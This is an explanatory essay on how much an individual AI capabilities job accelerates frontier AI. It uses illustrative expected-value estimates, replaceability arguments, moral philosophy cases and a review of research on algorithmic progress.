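# Does an ordinary AI job speed up frontier AI? Estimating the net impact of capabilities work

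## The question and the kinds of AI work it covers

Capabilities work makes AI systems better at tasks, whatever its effect on safety. The term covers most paid technical work in AI, from training the largest language models to tuning a shop's customer-service bot. *Anonymous advice*, a collection of expert opinions gathered by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, addresses whether people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe should take such jobs. It describes the question as hard and the jobs as potentially beneficial or harmful. People who face the choice need to know how much a particular job would speed up the development of the most capable general-purpose systems, and whether the good they could do would make up for it.

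Suppose an engineer has three job offers. The first is from a start-up that wants her to improve a model that copies a person's voice from a short recording. The second is from a firm that sells a customer-service chatbot but doesn't train its own large model, and instead pays a bigger company for each reply the chatbot gives. The third is from the pretraining team at a frontier lab, a company that trains frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date). The daily work might look much the same at all three, since she would write code and debug training or test runs.

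If she fears that AI will become very powerful before anyone can reliably control it, the offers differ a great deal. On the pretraining team, she would improve the frontier model itself. At the chatbot firm, her improvements would stay mostly inside one product, and the lab would gain mainly money. The voice start-up trains a model that can only produce speech, so her work there would affect frontier AI only if a lab picked up one of her methods or hired her. The voice job's victims are also the easiest to picture, since a fraudster can use a cloned voice to pose as somebody's son.

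As of late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI lead on tests of ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts one model from each at the top of the capabilities index maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. A month earlier, the same two companies held the top five places on the index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, with Google next. Google ranks first in blind votes by users on the Arena website, with Meta fourth and Anthropic fifth, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

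"Acceleration" here means the length of time by which some work brings forward the date at which AI reaches a given level of general capability. If the first AI able to run a research project unaided would arrive on 10 June 2030 without the engineer's work and on 9 June with it, her work has an acceleration of one day. An estimate also has to account for the chance that somebody else would have done the same work if she had declined.

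### How a frontier model is made and used

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of that pays for chips. Before training starts, people have to design processors, build data centres and write software that lets very large numbers of chips work on one problem. Others prepare the data by gathering text, images and audio from across the internet, removing duplicates, filtering out harmful material and converting the rest into a form a model can use. This takes a lot of human labour, including by workers who label examples by hand.

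Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text or other data. A language model predicts what comes next in a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Over billions or trillions of examples, the model learns a broad range of facts and patterns. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The engineers on a pretraining team choose the model's design, test changes at small scale, and keep the full-scale run from failing.

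Pretraining produces a base model, which has wide knowledge but is not yet a good assistant. Post-training then shapes this model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a chosen set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and developers reward the outputs they want. The reward may be based on people's preferences between answers or on an automatic check, which suits mathematics and computer code because a program can often verify the answer.

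How much each stage matters has shifted in the last two years. The August 2024 update of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) judged that larger models trained on more data contribute most to progress toward transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It rated fine-tuning and applications as less likely to contribute directly. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Someone who relies on the 2024 ranking to choose a frontier lab's reinforcement-learning team over its pretraining team may therefore speed up frontier AI almost as much. The same technique contributes less to frontier progress at the chatbot firm, where it adapts an existing model to one firm's customers.

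Inference, or serving, means running a trained model to produce outputs, such as an itinerary for someone planning a trip. It used to be cheap compared with training, but reasoning systems now write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which improves their results on hard problems and uses more computation. Engineers who make inference faster can therefore help these systems produce better answers as well as lower costs. Reinforcement learning also relies on inference to generate the attempts that earn rewards, so faster inference can reduce the cost of training too.

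The last link in the chain is the product, such as ChatGPT, which surrounds OpenAI's models with a chat window, web access, filters and other software. Other companies can reach a lab's model through an application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another, and build their own products around it. They pay by the token, a fragment of a word. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a customer-service exchange with 5,000 tokens in and 500 out would send about six cents to Anthropic. The work in the engineer's second offer would bring a lab money through small payments like this. Labs also study how people use their released systems and use what they learn to correct them through further fine-tuning, so the chain is partly a loop.

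### Six classes of work

Job titles are a poor guide to where on this chain a person works. An "AI engineer" may train a frontier model or connect a booking form to one. The classes below therefore group jobs by how the work can affect frontier models.

1. Training frontier models. This includes the preparation of training data, pretraining and post-training at a frontier lab, along with the lab's private research into better model designs and training methods. The engineer's third offer belongs here.
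2. Chips, training infrastructure and large-scale serving. People in this class design processors, run data centres, and write the software that keeps thousands of chips busy. Many of them work for a chip maker or a cloud company. 80,000 Hours notes that many of its considerations about frontier companies also apply to hardware firms such as Nvidia.
3. Sales, fundraising and operations at a frontier lab, together with marketing, design, communications, recruitment and product work. None of these people needs to touch a model. They bring in the customers, investors and staff that let the lab train the next one, and 80,000 Hours lists their jobs beside capabilities research among those that mainly serve to make the company succeed and speed up progress.
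4. Published general methods and open-source tools. A university group may publish a cheaper way to train neural networks, or a programmer may maintain a free software library that speeds up training. Any lab can then use the result.
5. Products built on others' models, or application work. The firm does not train a frontier model; it writes the software around one, and perhaps fine-tunes it. The chatbot offer is of this kind.
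6. Narrow models, which are models built for one kind of task, such as cloning voices or generating images. The voice start-up trains one.

People who train frontier models change them directly. People who publish methods, build applications or train narrow models usually affect frontier models through spillover, which happens when a technique, tool, dataset or person from one area of AI ends up improving them. The transformer, a neural network design that helps a model focus on the most relevant parts of its input, shows how widely a method can spread. It brought large improvements in translation, image recognition and speech recognition, and most leading general-purpose models now use it. The average start-up's code is unlikely to spread that widely, but a method that every lab will adopt can look the same at first as one that only a single product will ever use.

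How work is classified depends on the task rather than the employer. For example, a chatbot firm that releases its training software publicly gives tools to everyone, including frontier labs. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and work through a long job, is harder to classify. Application firms write a great deal of it for their own products, but the same ideas can make any strong model more capable.

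Image generators are also hard to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts them as general-purpose AI and lists Midjourney beside Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the question of speed, however, Midjourney's engineers belong with those working on narrow models, because a company that trains only an image generator is not training a candidate for the most capable general model. Image work on a lab's flagship model is frontier training.

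Safety research has no class of its own because the classes are based on the effects of work, not its purpose. For example, researchers widely regard reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique because it makes a model behave more as people want, but 80,000 Hours says that it has also arguably sped up the whole field. A safety researcher at a frontier lab may reduce risk on balance, but one has to count both the safety benefit and the speedup to know.

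Some work spreads AI without accelerating it. In distillation, for example, developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This can give a small company abilities that were recently expensive, and it makes misuse harder to contain. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so developers cannot use it directly to improve the most advanced models, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. For people who do such work, who gets the resulting model is a bigger concern than when transformative AI arrives.

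### Three questions that often run together

Arguments about AI jobs tend to mix up whether the work speeds up frontier AI, whether faster frontier AI is bad, and whether the product itself harms people. In *Ethics and prospects of AI related jobs*, an online forum thread, a job-seeker describes many openings to build applications on generative AI and asks which are good for society. One commenter separates "x-risk reasons" (x-risk is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) from all other reasons, and argues that a person who only commercialises available technology adds at most a negligible amount to x-risk.

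The separation helps, but "x-risk reasons" still combines two claims. Someone can agree that application work barely speeds up frontier AI and still think that faster frontier progress would be good. The reply also offers an intuition but no measurement. 80,000 Hours agrees that applications do less to speed up progress directly, but adds that good products attract investment, which pays for faster fundamental progress. The reply mostly leaves out this indirect effect.

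Whether a job speeds up frontier AI is a causal question, and evidence can narrow the range of answers. Relevant evidence includes what makes models better, how much a lab gains from one more employee, and where the lab's money and ideas come from. In principle, people should reach the same estimate whether they welcome fast progress or dread it.

They disagree about what the number means. Those who worry about acceleration point out that the leading companies aim to build highly powerful general AI, and that there is no proven method for keeping such a system to the goals people set for it. If the system arrives before the method, people could lose control of it with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that current systems lack the abilities this would take but are improving in relevant ones, such as autonomous operation. On this view, acceleration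 leaves researchers and governments with less of the time they need. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, Joe Rogero argues that without an ironclad way to align AI with human interests, frontier capabilities research hastens human extinction, and he advises every engineer who asks to stay out of frontier labs. Many researchers do not share the concern. In 2024, 80,000 Hours described Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as a prominent sceptic of AI safety. *Don't believe the hype*, a column from the education company DeepLearning.AI, holds that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can is decades away or longer. That claim is about timing more than danger, but anyone who accepts it has less reason to worry about a small acceleration today. Other people take the danger seriously but dispute that slower progress would be safer.

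Judging a job's direct harm doesn't require a view on whether the job speeds up frontier AI. The job-seeker in the forum thread gives the example of an automated doctor, which would probably help many people if it were good but might do more harm than good if it were rushed. Neither outcome depends on when transformative AI arrives. The engineer with three offers could decide that the voice start-up adds nothing to the frontier and still refuse the job because the company will sell to anybody who pays. Or she could find that its main customers are patients who have lost their speech, and accept.

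## Estimating what one job adds: the expected-value calculation

The engineer needs numbers to compare how much her three job offers would speed up frontier AI. An expected-value calculation multiplies the size of each possible effect by its probability and adds up the results. She can use it to weigh a small, likely harm (the time by which her work brings frontier AI forward) against a larger benefit that may never come (the safety research she might do later with what she has learned). The inputs here are illustrative round numbers, not measurements.

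### From years worked to time brought forward

Suppose the engineer would spend three years on the pretraining team, and that the frontier labs together have the effective labour of 10,000 average researchers. Effective labour counts people by output, so someone who gets twice as much done as the average counts as two. If the engineer is average, her share is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%.

Adding 0.01% to the workforce probably speeds up progress by less than 0.01%, because researchers wait for the same chips and some repeat experiments that a rival lab has already run in secret. The elasticity of progress with respect to labour is the percentage by which progress speeds up when effective labour grows by 1%. If the speed of progress is proportional to L^e, where L is effective labour and e is the elasticity, then a small fractional increase s in labour raises the speed by a fraction of about e ×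 s. With an elasticity of 0.5, her 0.01% makes frontier progress 0.005% faster. Over three years that comes to 3 × 0.00005 = 0.00015 years, or about 79 minutes. Progress returns to its old speed when she leaves, but every later milestone still arrives about 79 minutes sooner.

The next person to join a field usually adds less than the average person in it, so a common mistake is to estimate her contribution by dividing the field's whole output by its headcount. Multiplying that average by the elasticity corrects the estimate. At an elasticity of 0.5, she adds half the average.

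Some of her work would have happened without her, because the lab would have hired somebody else. If that is true of half of it, she brings frontier AI forward by about 39 minutes. The last factor is relevance, the fraction of the work that reaches frontier models. On the pretraining team it is close to 100%, so the figure stays where it is. The whole formula is:

> time brought forward = years worked × elasticity × share of effective frontier labour × fraction not replaced × relevance
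>
> 3 × 0.5 × 1/10,000 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.000075 years, or about 39 minutes

Suppose that 1% of her work at the voice start-up ends up in frontier models, through a borrowed method or a colleague who later joins a lab. The estimated speed-up then falls to about 24 seconds, using the share she would have if she did the same amount of work at a lab. A pretraining researcher worth 100 average ones would bring frontier AI forward by about 2.7 days, so the effects of two people who both call themselves machine-learning engineers can differ by a factor of about 10,000.

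The formula covers only labour. Her code at the chatbot firm might have a relevance as low as the voice start-up's, but the firm also pays a lab for every reply, and estimating the effect of how the lab uses that money requires a separate calculation.

Even for the pretraining job, 39 minutes is a rough estimate. It falls to 38 seconds with an elasticity of 0.2, a share of 1 in 50,000 and a lab that could replace 90% of her work, and rises to ten and a half hours with an elasticity of 0.8, a share of 1 in 2,000 and no replacement. The calculation is more useful for comparing jobs than for estimating the exact effect of one, because an error in the elasticity affects every job alike.

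### Setting later safety work against the lost time

Three years on a pretraining team would also give the engineer career capital, meaning skills, credentials, connections and savings that make later work more effective. Suppose she then spends three years on safety research. That field is much smaller, so we assume her share of it is 1 in 1,000. We keep an elasticity of 0.5, half of the work replaced and full relevance. The same formula gives 0.00075 years, or about 6.6 hours of the entire safety field's work.

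If AI arrives 39 minutes sooner, the safety field has 39 fewer minutes to work before it arrives. If that is the only harm, the pretraining job breaks even when she has about a 10% chance of making the move, since 10% of 6.6 hours is about 39 minutes. The result depends heavily on the job and the person.

| Three years in this job | Time brought forward | Chance of moving to safety needed to break even |
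|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, average researcher | 39 minutes | 10% |
| Pretraining, worth 100 average researchers there and in safety | 2.7 days | about 10% |
| Pretraining, worth 100 there but average in safety | 2.7 days | cannot break even |
| Narrow voice model, average engineer | 24 seconds | 0.1% |

The person in the third row is outstanding at engineering large training runs, but her talent is of no special use in safety research. She would take about 66 hours from the safety field and give back at most 6.6.

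The calculation should count only the change the job makes to her chance of ending up in safety. If that chance is 30% without the lab job and 35% with it, the job adds only five percentage points, which is too little in the first row. The job can also lower the chance. MacAskill (2014) warns in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* that people who take lucrative jobs to give the money away may end up keeping it if their colleagues gradually change their values. An engineer who plans to leave a lab after three years runs a similar risk.

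She might also be able to get a safety job now, and over six years she could add about 13.1 hours of the safety field's work. If she instead spent three years at the lab and then three in safety, she would have to become about 2.1 times as productive in safety as she is today to match that and make up for the 39 minutes. That is possible for someone fresh from university, who has a lot to learn from the people who train the largest models, but much less likely for someone who already does good safety research.

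One of the anonymous experts 80,000 Hours consulted reaches a similar conclusion about junior staff without calculating it. This expert thinks that, across a fairly wide range of views about the danger, the skills a junior person gains at a lab probably do more good than their contribution to capabilities does harm. The expert adds that the advice would probably change for anyone who became confident that a month of faster capabilities does much more harm than a month of extra alignment research does good.

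### What the calculation leaves out

To add that condition to the calculation, suppose an hour of lost time does as much damage as losing w hours of the safety field's work. The break-even chance then changes from 10% to w × 10%. At w = 10 it is 100%, so the average pretraining researcher breaks even only if the job guarantees a move she would otherwise never have made. There are good reasons to think w is greater than one.

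Some research has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the result of the one before, so extra staff can't make up for a late start. Another of the experts in the 80,000 Hours collection imagines a problem that would take 20 years to solve before anyone has artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) and 10 years to solve with one available to study. In this example, humanity survives only five years after AGI appears, which is enough time to solve half of the problem. The other half takes 10 years at the slower rate, so researchers have to start at least 10 years before AGI arrives. For a problem like this, 6.6 hours of additional work spread across a thousand researchers may be worth less than 39 minutes of calendar time.

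Governments also need time to prepare. A parliament might take two years to pass a law, and a regulator another year to hire inspectors, and a better technique for training honest models won't speed up either. Any harm to their preparation is in addition to the 39 minutes lost to safety research. Anyone who thinks faster progress is safer or better would make w smaller or even negative, in which case the job would need no later safety career to justify it.

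The formula also treats the labs as a single workforce. But an improvement at a lab that trails the leader by three months may not change when anyone first reaches a given level of capability. It may also frighten the leader into spending more. A third expert in the same collection notes that capabilities work can encourage others to invest in similar work or pay for larger training runs, which would add to the direct effect. The expert also says some work matters less than it seems, because it suits only today's hardware or resembles what others are already doing. If a second lab would have found the same method six months later, the first lab's lead shrinks once the second catches up.

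### An estimate for a 400-hour project

A user of an online forum estimated the harm of a real project, a tool to automate part of programming. The machine-learning engineer building it knew about the risks of AI but doubted that a project of this size affected them significantly. The forum user assumed 400 hours of work, a fifth of a working year, and concluded that because the project would speed up AI, people now alive would lose a combined 17 years or so of life in expectation, or about 370 hours of life for each hour of work.

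Most of that figure comes from the size of the world's population. Seventeen years divided among eight billion people is about seven hundredths of a second each. As a simple reconstruction, suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, whenever it arrives. If AI arrives one second earlier, each person loses a tenth of a second of life in expectation, so the project only has to bring AI forward by two-thirds of a second to reach 17 years in total. If earlier AI is also more likely to end in disaster, a smaller speedup would be enough. A fifth of a year on the pretraining team, with the illustrative inputs used above, brings AI forward by more than two and a half minutes. On these assumptions, the forum estimate therefore implies only a small speedup from one small project.

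The estimate's weak point is that it starts from an average over all AI projects. Another forum user objected that the main danger comes from work that moves the frontier, most of which happens at the largest labs. Average capabilities work might even slow progress by keeping people busy on other things, though it might also draw more people into AI, some of whom would end up near the frontier. The person who made the estimate agreed that the average is a poor guide to any particular project. It would help to know whether the labs' own programmers would use this project's tool. If they would, the project could do more harm than estimated. If nobody at a lab ever hears of it, it will probably have almost no effect on when transformative AI arrives.

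Readers of the estimate also complained that it counted only harms. Its author replied that the tool had no safety purpose and that no other benefit seemed large enough to compare with the harms. But the author then noticed a more serious problem, which is that delay has little value if nobody can do much to make advanced AI's arrival safer. In that case, people alive today lose by waiting for whatever good the technology would bring.

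The same arithmetic explains why a tiny chance of a very large harm still counts. Losing 39 minutes of preparation will almost certainly make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens, because researchers will finish their work well before the dangerous system arrives or well after it. But suppose each extra year of preparation lowers the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point. Then losing 39 minutes raises that chance by less than one in a million, which for eight billion people is about 6,000 deaths in expectation. If an hour of the field's work is worth an hour of preparation, the 6.6 hours from her later safety work would prevent about 60,000. High stakes make the decision important, but they don't determine which option is better, because they increase both figures in proportion.

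### A small part of one field and a large part of another

The break-even calculation gives a favorable result for the average researcher mainly because she makes up a larger share of the safety field than of the frontier workforce. Paul Christiano made the same comparison in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer thread from spring 2021, shortly after he left OpenAI. He used it to explain why he wasn't very worried about speeding up AI through his research on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). He argued that even if he tried full-time to push the field forward, he would be a small part of that effort, while he was a much larger part of the work that people would regret not having finished if AI came sooner. He also wasn't trying to push the field forward, so any speedup would be a side effect.

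Let a be a person's share of frontier labour and b their share of safety labour, with everything else equal. The benefit of a year of alignment research is b of a year's safety work, multiplied by the formula's elasticity and the fraction not replaced. The harm is a of a year's frontier progress, multiplied by the same two factors and by the fraction of the research that also improves capabilities. If b is ten times a, and a fifth of the research also improves capabilities, the benefit is 50 times the harm. This is a strong argument for doing alignment research that also makes models somewhat more capable. It supports the pretraining job less, because there the acceleration is certain and the safety work may never happen.

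Christiano said the comparison fails if alignment work isn't helping much, though he would then have more important reasons to stop doing it. He thought people who worry about accidentally doing harm often make a large quantitative error, because changing the world a great deal usually takes a lot of deliberate effort. An expert in the 80,000 Hours collection similarly argues that a project that isn't aiming at faster AI probably has a very small effect compared with the many that are. The expert still recommends discussing such a project with others beforehand, given the stakes.

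A commenter in the same thread questioned the small share, arguing that if people who worry about AI safety are broadly right, they are right about some important things in AI's development that most machine-learning researchers get wrong. That could make them as productive in capabilities work as a much larger fraction of the field. The commenter thought the overall point still stood. But if this foresight makes one such person as productive as ten ordinary capabilities researchers, a share of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 1,000, and the tenfold advantage used above disappears unless the same foresight is equally useful in safety research.

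Later events have strengthened the reply. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over concerns about safety, started in 2021 and is now one of the leading frontier labs. A calculation based on the number of safety-minded people in 2021 would have missed most of that. The lesson may be weaker today because the belief that AI could soon match human abilities is no longer unusual at the labs, so one more person who holds it adds less than in 2021.

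The size of the field alone doesn't show that one more researcher hardly matters, because some researchers contribute far more than others. Suppose the 6,000 people who publish at NeurIPS, a large annual conference on machine learning, are the whole effective workforce. With the other inputs unchanged, three years of one author's work would bring frontier AI forward by about 66 minutes on average. Before large general language models took over, however, many researchers fine-tuned small neural networks for a single language task, and larger models soon made much of that work obsolete. If only 300 of the 6,000 do work that reaches the frontier, and those 300 contribute equally, the average is still 66 minutes, but each of the 300 brings frontier AI forward by about 22 hours and the other 5,700 don't bring it forward at all.

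So a doctoral student with an ordinary project in applied machine learning has less reason to worry than the headcount suggests, and a student who has found a cheaper way to train large models has much more. The argument also omits the second half of Christiano's comparison, which is the good that the person would do. Without some estimate of that good, nobody can tell whether a share of 1 in 6,000 is small enough.

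### Would someone else have done the work?

People who dismiss the question most often point to the fraction not replaced. They argue that a frontier lab has far more applicants than posts, so if the engineer declines, somebody else will write the same code.

MacAskill illustrates the basic logic with Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire a slightly less efficient doctor who might save nine, so Sophie would add one life a week by accepting. He applies the same reasoning to harm. If Sophie became an engineer at a petrochemical company and gave away much of her pay, she would probably cause no more carbon dioxide emissions than whoever would otherwise have taken the job. Nobody would be worse off because she took it, and the people her donations help would be better off. He argues that even the people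 climate change harms most would want her to accept if they understood the situation.

The donations matter to this argument because almost no one who took the job in her place would give away as much. A lab researcher could reason the same way. With the illustrative inputs, she could offset her 39 minutes by funding one average safety researcher for about three and a half months, provided the safety field is short of money rather than capable people.

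But the petrochemical case depends on Sophie doing no more harm than her replacement, and a frontier lab tries to choose the candidate who will speed it up most. As 80,000 Hours argues, hiring rounds select imperfectly, but a job offer is still evidence that the person will do the work better than the next in line. If the work is harmful, someone who does it better does more harm. The engineer could avoid this by working badly on purpose. MacAskill points to Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his munitions factories inefficiently while using the profits to save 1,200 Jews. At an AI lab, the engineer would have to deceive her colleagues every day, and she would probably not get the promotions and references she went there for.

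Selection is one of several reasons to think that replacement is incomplete. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) adds that an employer may be unable to find anyone suitable at the same salary, in which case the post stays empty. If the employer does find a replacement, another organisation loses the work that person would have done. The article also points out that an effect, including a harmful one, can be smaller than it looks and still be large.

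Benjamin Todd's thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012) distinguishes a "Simple Analysis", which compares a person with one replacement, from a more sophisticated one that follows the whole chain of replacements. The distinction matters a lot for AI labs because they hire from each other. Suppose the engineer would contribute 1 unit of work a year at Lab A. She declines, and Lab A hires someone from Lab B who contributes 0.9. Lab B hires someone from Lab C who contributes 0.8, and Lab C can't fill the gap. Labs A and B have each lost only 0.1, but Lab C has lost 0.8. Frontier labs as a group have therefore lost 1 unit, which is all the work she would have added. If the person who contributes 0.8 had come from a bank instead, the labs would have lost only 0.2.

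Economists can express the same idea without tracing each move. In a simple competitive market, one more person willing to work at the going salary pushes pay down slightly, so employers hire a few more people and some existing workers leave for other jobs. The fraction of the new person's work that is additional is D / (D + S). When pay rises by 1%, D is the percentage by which employers cut hiring, and S is the percentage by which the number of willing and qualified workers grows. If the two are equal, the answer is one half, as in the worked example. If a lab has a fixed number of posts and a long queue of equally good applicants, D is zero and whoever takes the post is fully replaceable. If qualified people are scarce and higher pay attracts hardly any more of them, S is close to zero and nearly all of the work is additional.

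Frontier labs pay high salaries and hire quickly, which 80,000 Hours takes as a sign that talent is a substantial bottleneck for them. This suggests that people with rare skills are hard to replace. It is weaker evidence about junior posts, since a company can be desperate for experts in large training runs and still have hundreds of good applicants for an entry-level job. The 2015 article suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. An answer such as "we'd take the runner-up" is better evidence about that job than a general rule.

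80,000 Hours also says that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. That seems right for choosing between classes of work. Raising the share of her work that the lab couldn't replace from 10% to 100% changes the pretraining job's estimate tenfold, from about 8 minutes to 79, but relevance alone creates a 100-fold difference between that job and the voice start-up. Replaceability can matter more for deciding whether to take the pretraining job at all. If the lab would replace 90% of her work and the safety team only half, the break-even chance falls to 2%. If the lab couldn't replace her and the safety team could replace 90% of what she did, it rises to 100%.

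In its early years, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero once you account for who else would have taken the job, and used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful careers. In 2015 it apologised for presenting too simple a view and for being slow to correct it. By then it was mainly concerned that the argument had put people off jobs at organisations that do a lot of good. An engineer can't consistently use the argument to excuse the pretraining job and then ignore it when she counts the benefits of her later safety work.

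### George and the chemical weapons factory

Even a correct estimate of replaceability measures only the difference a person makes, and doesn't settle whether taking part is morally excusable. The philosopher Bernard Williams devised a well-known case to test this in 1973. In MacAskill's retelling, George is offered a job at a factory that makes chemical weapons, which he opposes on principle. If he refuses, someone else will take the job and work with far greater zeal, so the factory will produce more weapons. Judged only by the difference he would make, George should accept, because he would slow production. Williams argued that George still has a strong ethical reason to refuse, because he would be spending his working life on something that goes against his deepest commitments.

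The engineer has a weaker excuse than George. His replacement would do more harm than he would, but hers would probably do a little less, since the lab chose her over that person. If "someone else would do it" doesn't fully justify George taking the job, it certainly doesn't justify her taking hers. She could answer that she would be careful and the runner-up might be reckless. Her care could matter in a job with a say over what the lab builds or releases, but most people who debug training runs have little say over either.

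MacAskill grants that Williams is right about George, but he doubts that the case applies to everyone in a controversial job. Some people have no deep commitment against the work, and others have one that rests on a mistake. For example, a climate campaigner may be disgusted by the idea of joining a petrochemical company because people who work there usually make climate change worse. He argues that if she could do more against climate change by taking the job and giving away her salary, integrity requires her to revise that feeling. He cites Friedrich Engels, who worked at a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research.

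This reply helps the engineer only if the benefits are real. If she would take the pretraining job as the most effective route into safety research, her aversion to it may be like the campaigner's disgust. But then much of the case for the job depends on the chance that she will leave for safety work, which is one of the least certain numbers in the calculation. An engineer who has no such plan and thinks the lab's work endangers everyone is in a position much closer to George's.

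80,000 Hours uses a starker example. If a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim just before he does. Most moral theories that look beyond consequences agree, and 80,000 Hours adds that harmful work can also damage a person's character and reputation or encourage others to do the same. Williams did not think such reasons always outweigh the consequences. In another of his cases, a traveller named Jim can save 19 people by killing one who would have died anyway, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it. Jim can point to 19 people whom only he can save, but the engineer who says only that the lab would have hired somebody else has not yet named anyone who is better off because it hired her.

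## Experiments on which technical work improves frontier models

The pretraining job in the calculation had a relevance of close to 100%, but a frontier lab has many other technical teams. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours ranked scaling first and post-training last. Between them it placed better architectures, other algorithmic improvements and higher-quality data, which it thought might also play substantial roles. Its examples of technical jobs to avoid, unless you have great trust in the lab's leaders, followed the same order: scaling, architecture, optimisers (the rules for adjusting a model's weights during training) and hardware.

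That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in mid-2024. Researchers have since retrained models with one part changed at a time to see how much each part matters.

### Counting progress in saved compute

A new model usually beats an old one because the lab used more compute (computation) to train it and used that compute more efficiently. To separate the two effects, researchers track how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. They measure compute in operations, the individual additions and multiplications done during training. If a score that took 8 units of compute in 2022 takes 2 units in 2024, efficiency has quadrupled in two years, or doubled each year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although it also includes gains from better data.

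*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) applied the idea to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (plausible range 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold reduction each year. It also found that growth in compute contributed even more than better methods did, which supports 80,000 Hours' ranking of scaling first. But its data covered only pretraining, so it couldn't test the claim about post-training.

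The estimate depends on the performance level chosen. For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, got a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and 0.7 months at 88%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided relying on a single test by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale of capability. Epoch AI's capabilities index uses the same method. They then assumed that

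> C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation, the small and large models share a recipe, so differences in capability come from compute. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The three generations gave quite different values of k, and the plausible range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

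The highest estimates measure how fast other developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, fits a line for each score through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line implies that the compute needed falls 16-fold each year, and a weighted average of the lines implies 60-fold. Individual lines imply anything from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and a commenter on the paper's forum version objected that this spread shows the method is unreliable. The commenter also suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training were responsible for the result, but the author removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 44-fold. MIRI's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an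 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

Followers can use distillation, which a lab at the frontier can't do, so even a correct catch-up estimate is a poor guide to how fast the frontier moves. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises a similar problem with three well-known estimates, all of which are three- or fourfold a year. Their agreement is mostly a coincidence, because two of them concern training and the third concerns the cost of running a model.

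Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that published estimates of efficiency gains in pretraining range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error bars. Its own best guess for all training is 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That interval is too wide to base a career decision on the exact figure. The estimate also doesn't show whose work produced the gains.

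### Swapping the parts of a model one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the savings to particular changes. They started with a small modern transformer and ran ablations, meaning that they took out or reverted one component, retrained the model, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. They varied five things:

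- the activation function, which sets how each unit in the network responds to its input
- the way the network keeps track of word order
- the normalisation that keeps its internal numbers within a manageable range
- the schedule that makes weight adjustments larger or smaller as training goes on
- the optimiser

None of these five changes saved as much as a factor of two, and the choice of schedule made almost no difference. The researchers also compared the full modern model with an LSTM, a type of network that many language researchers used before the transformer. All the changes together saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so their effects partly overlap. Adding up the gains that researchers report for their own inventions will therefore overstate the total.

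A factor of 7.9 is also tiny beside the 22,000-fold saving that the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues implies for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained each design at many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, to see whether its advantage grew. Excluding the error that no model can remove, the modern transformer's error fell in proportion to compute^(−0.093) and the LSTM's in proportion to compute^(−0.067). This difference means that the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. A "retro" transformer, with four components reverted to roughly their 2017 form, had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one. Together, the modern versions of those components gave a small saving that barely depended on size.

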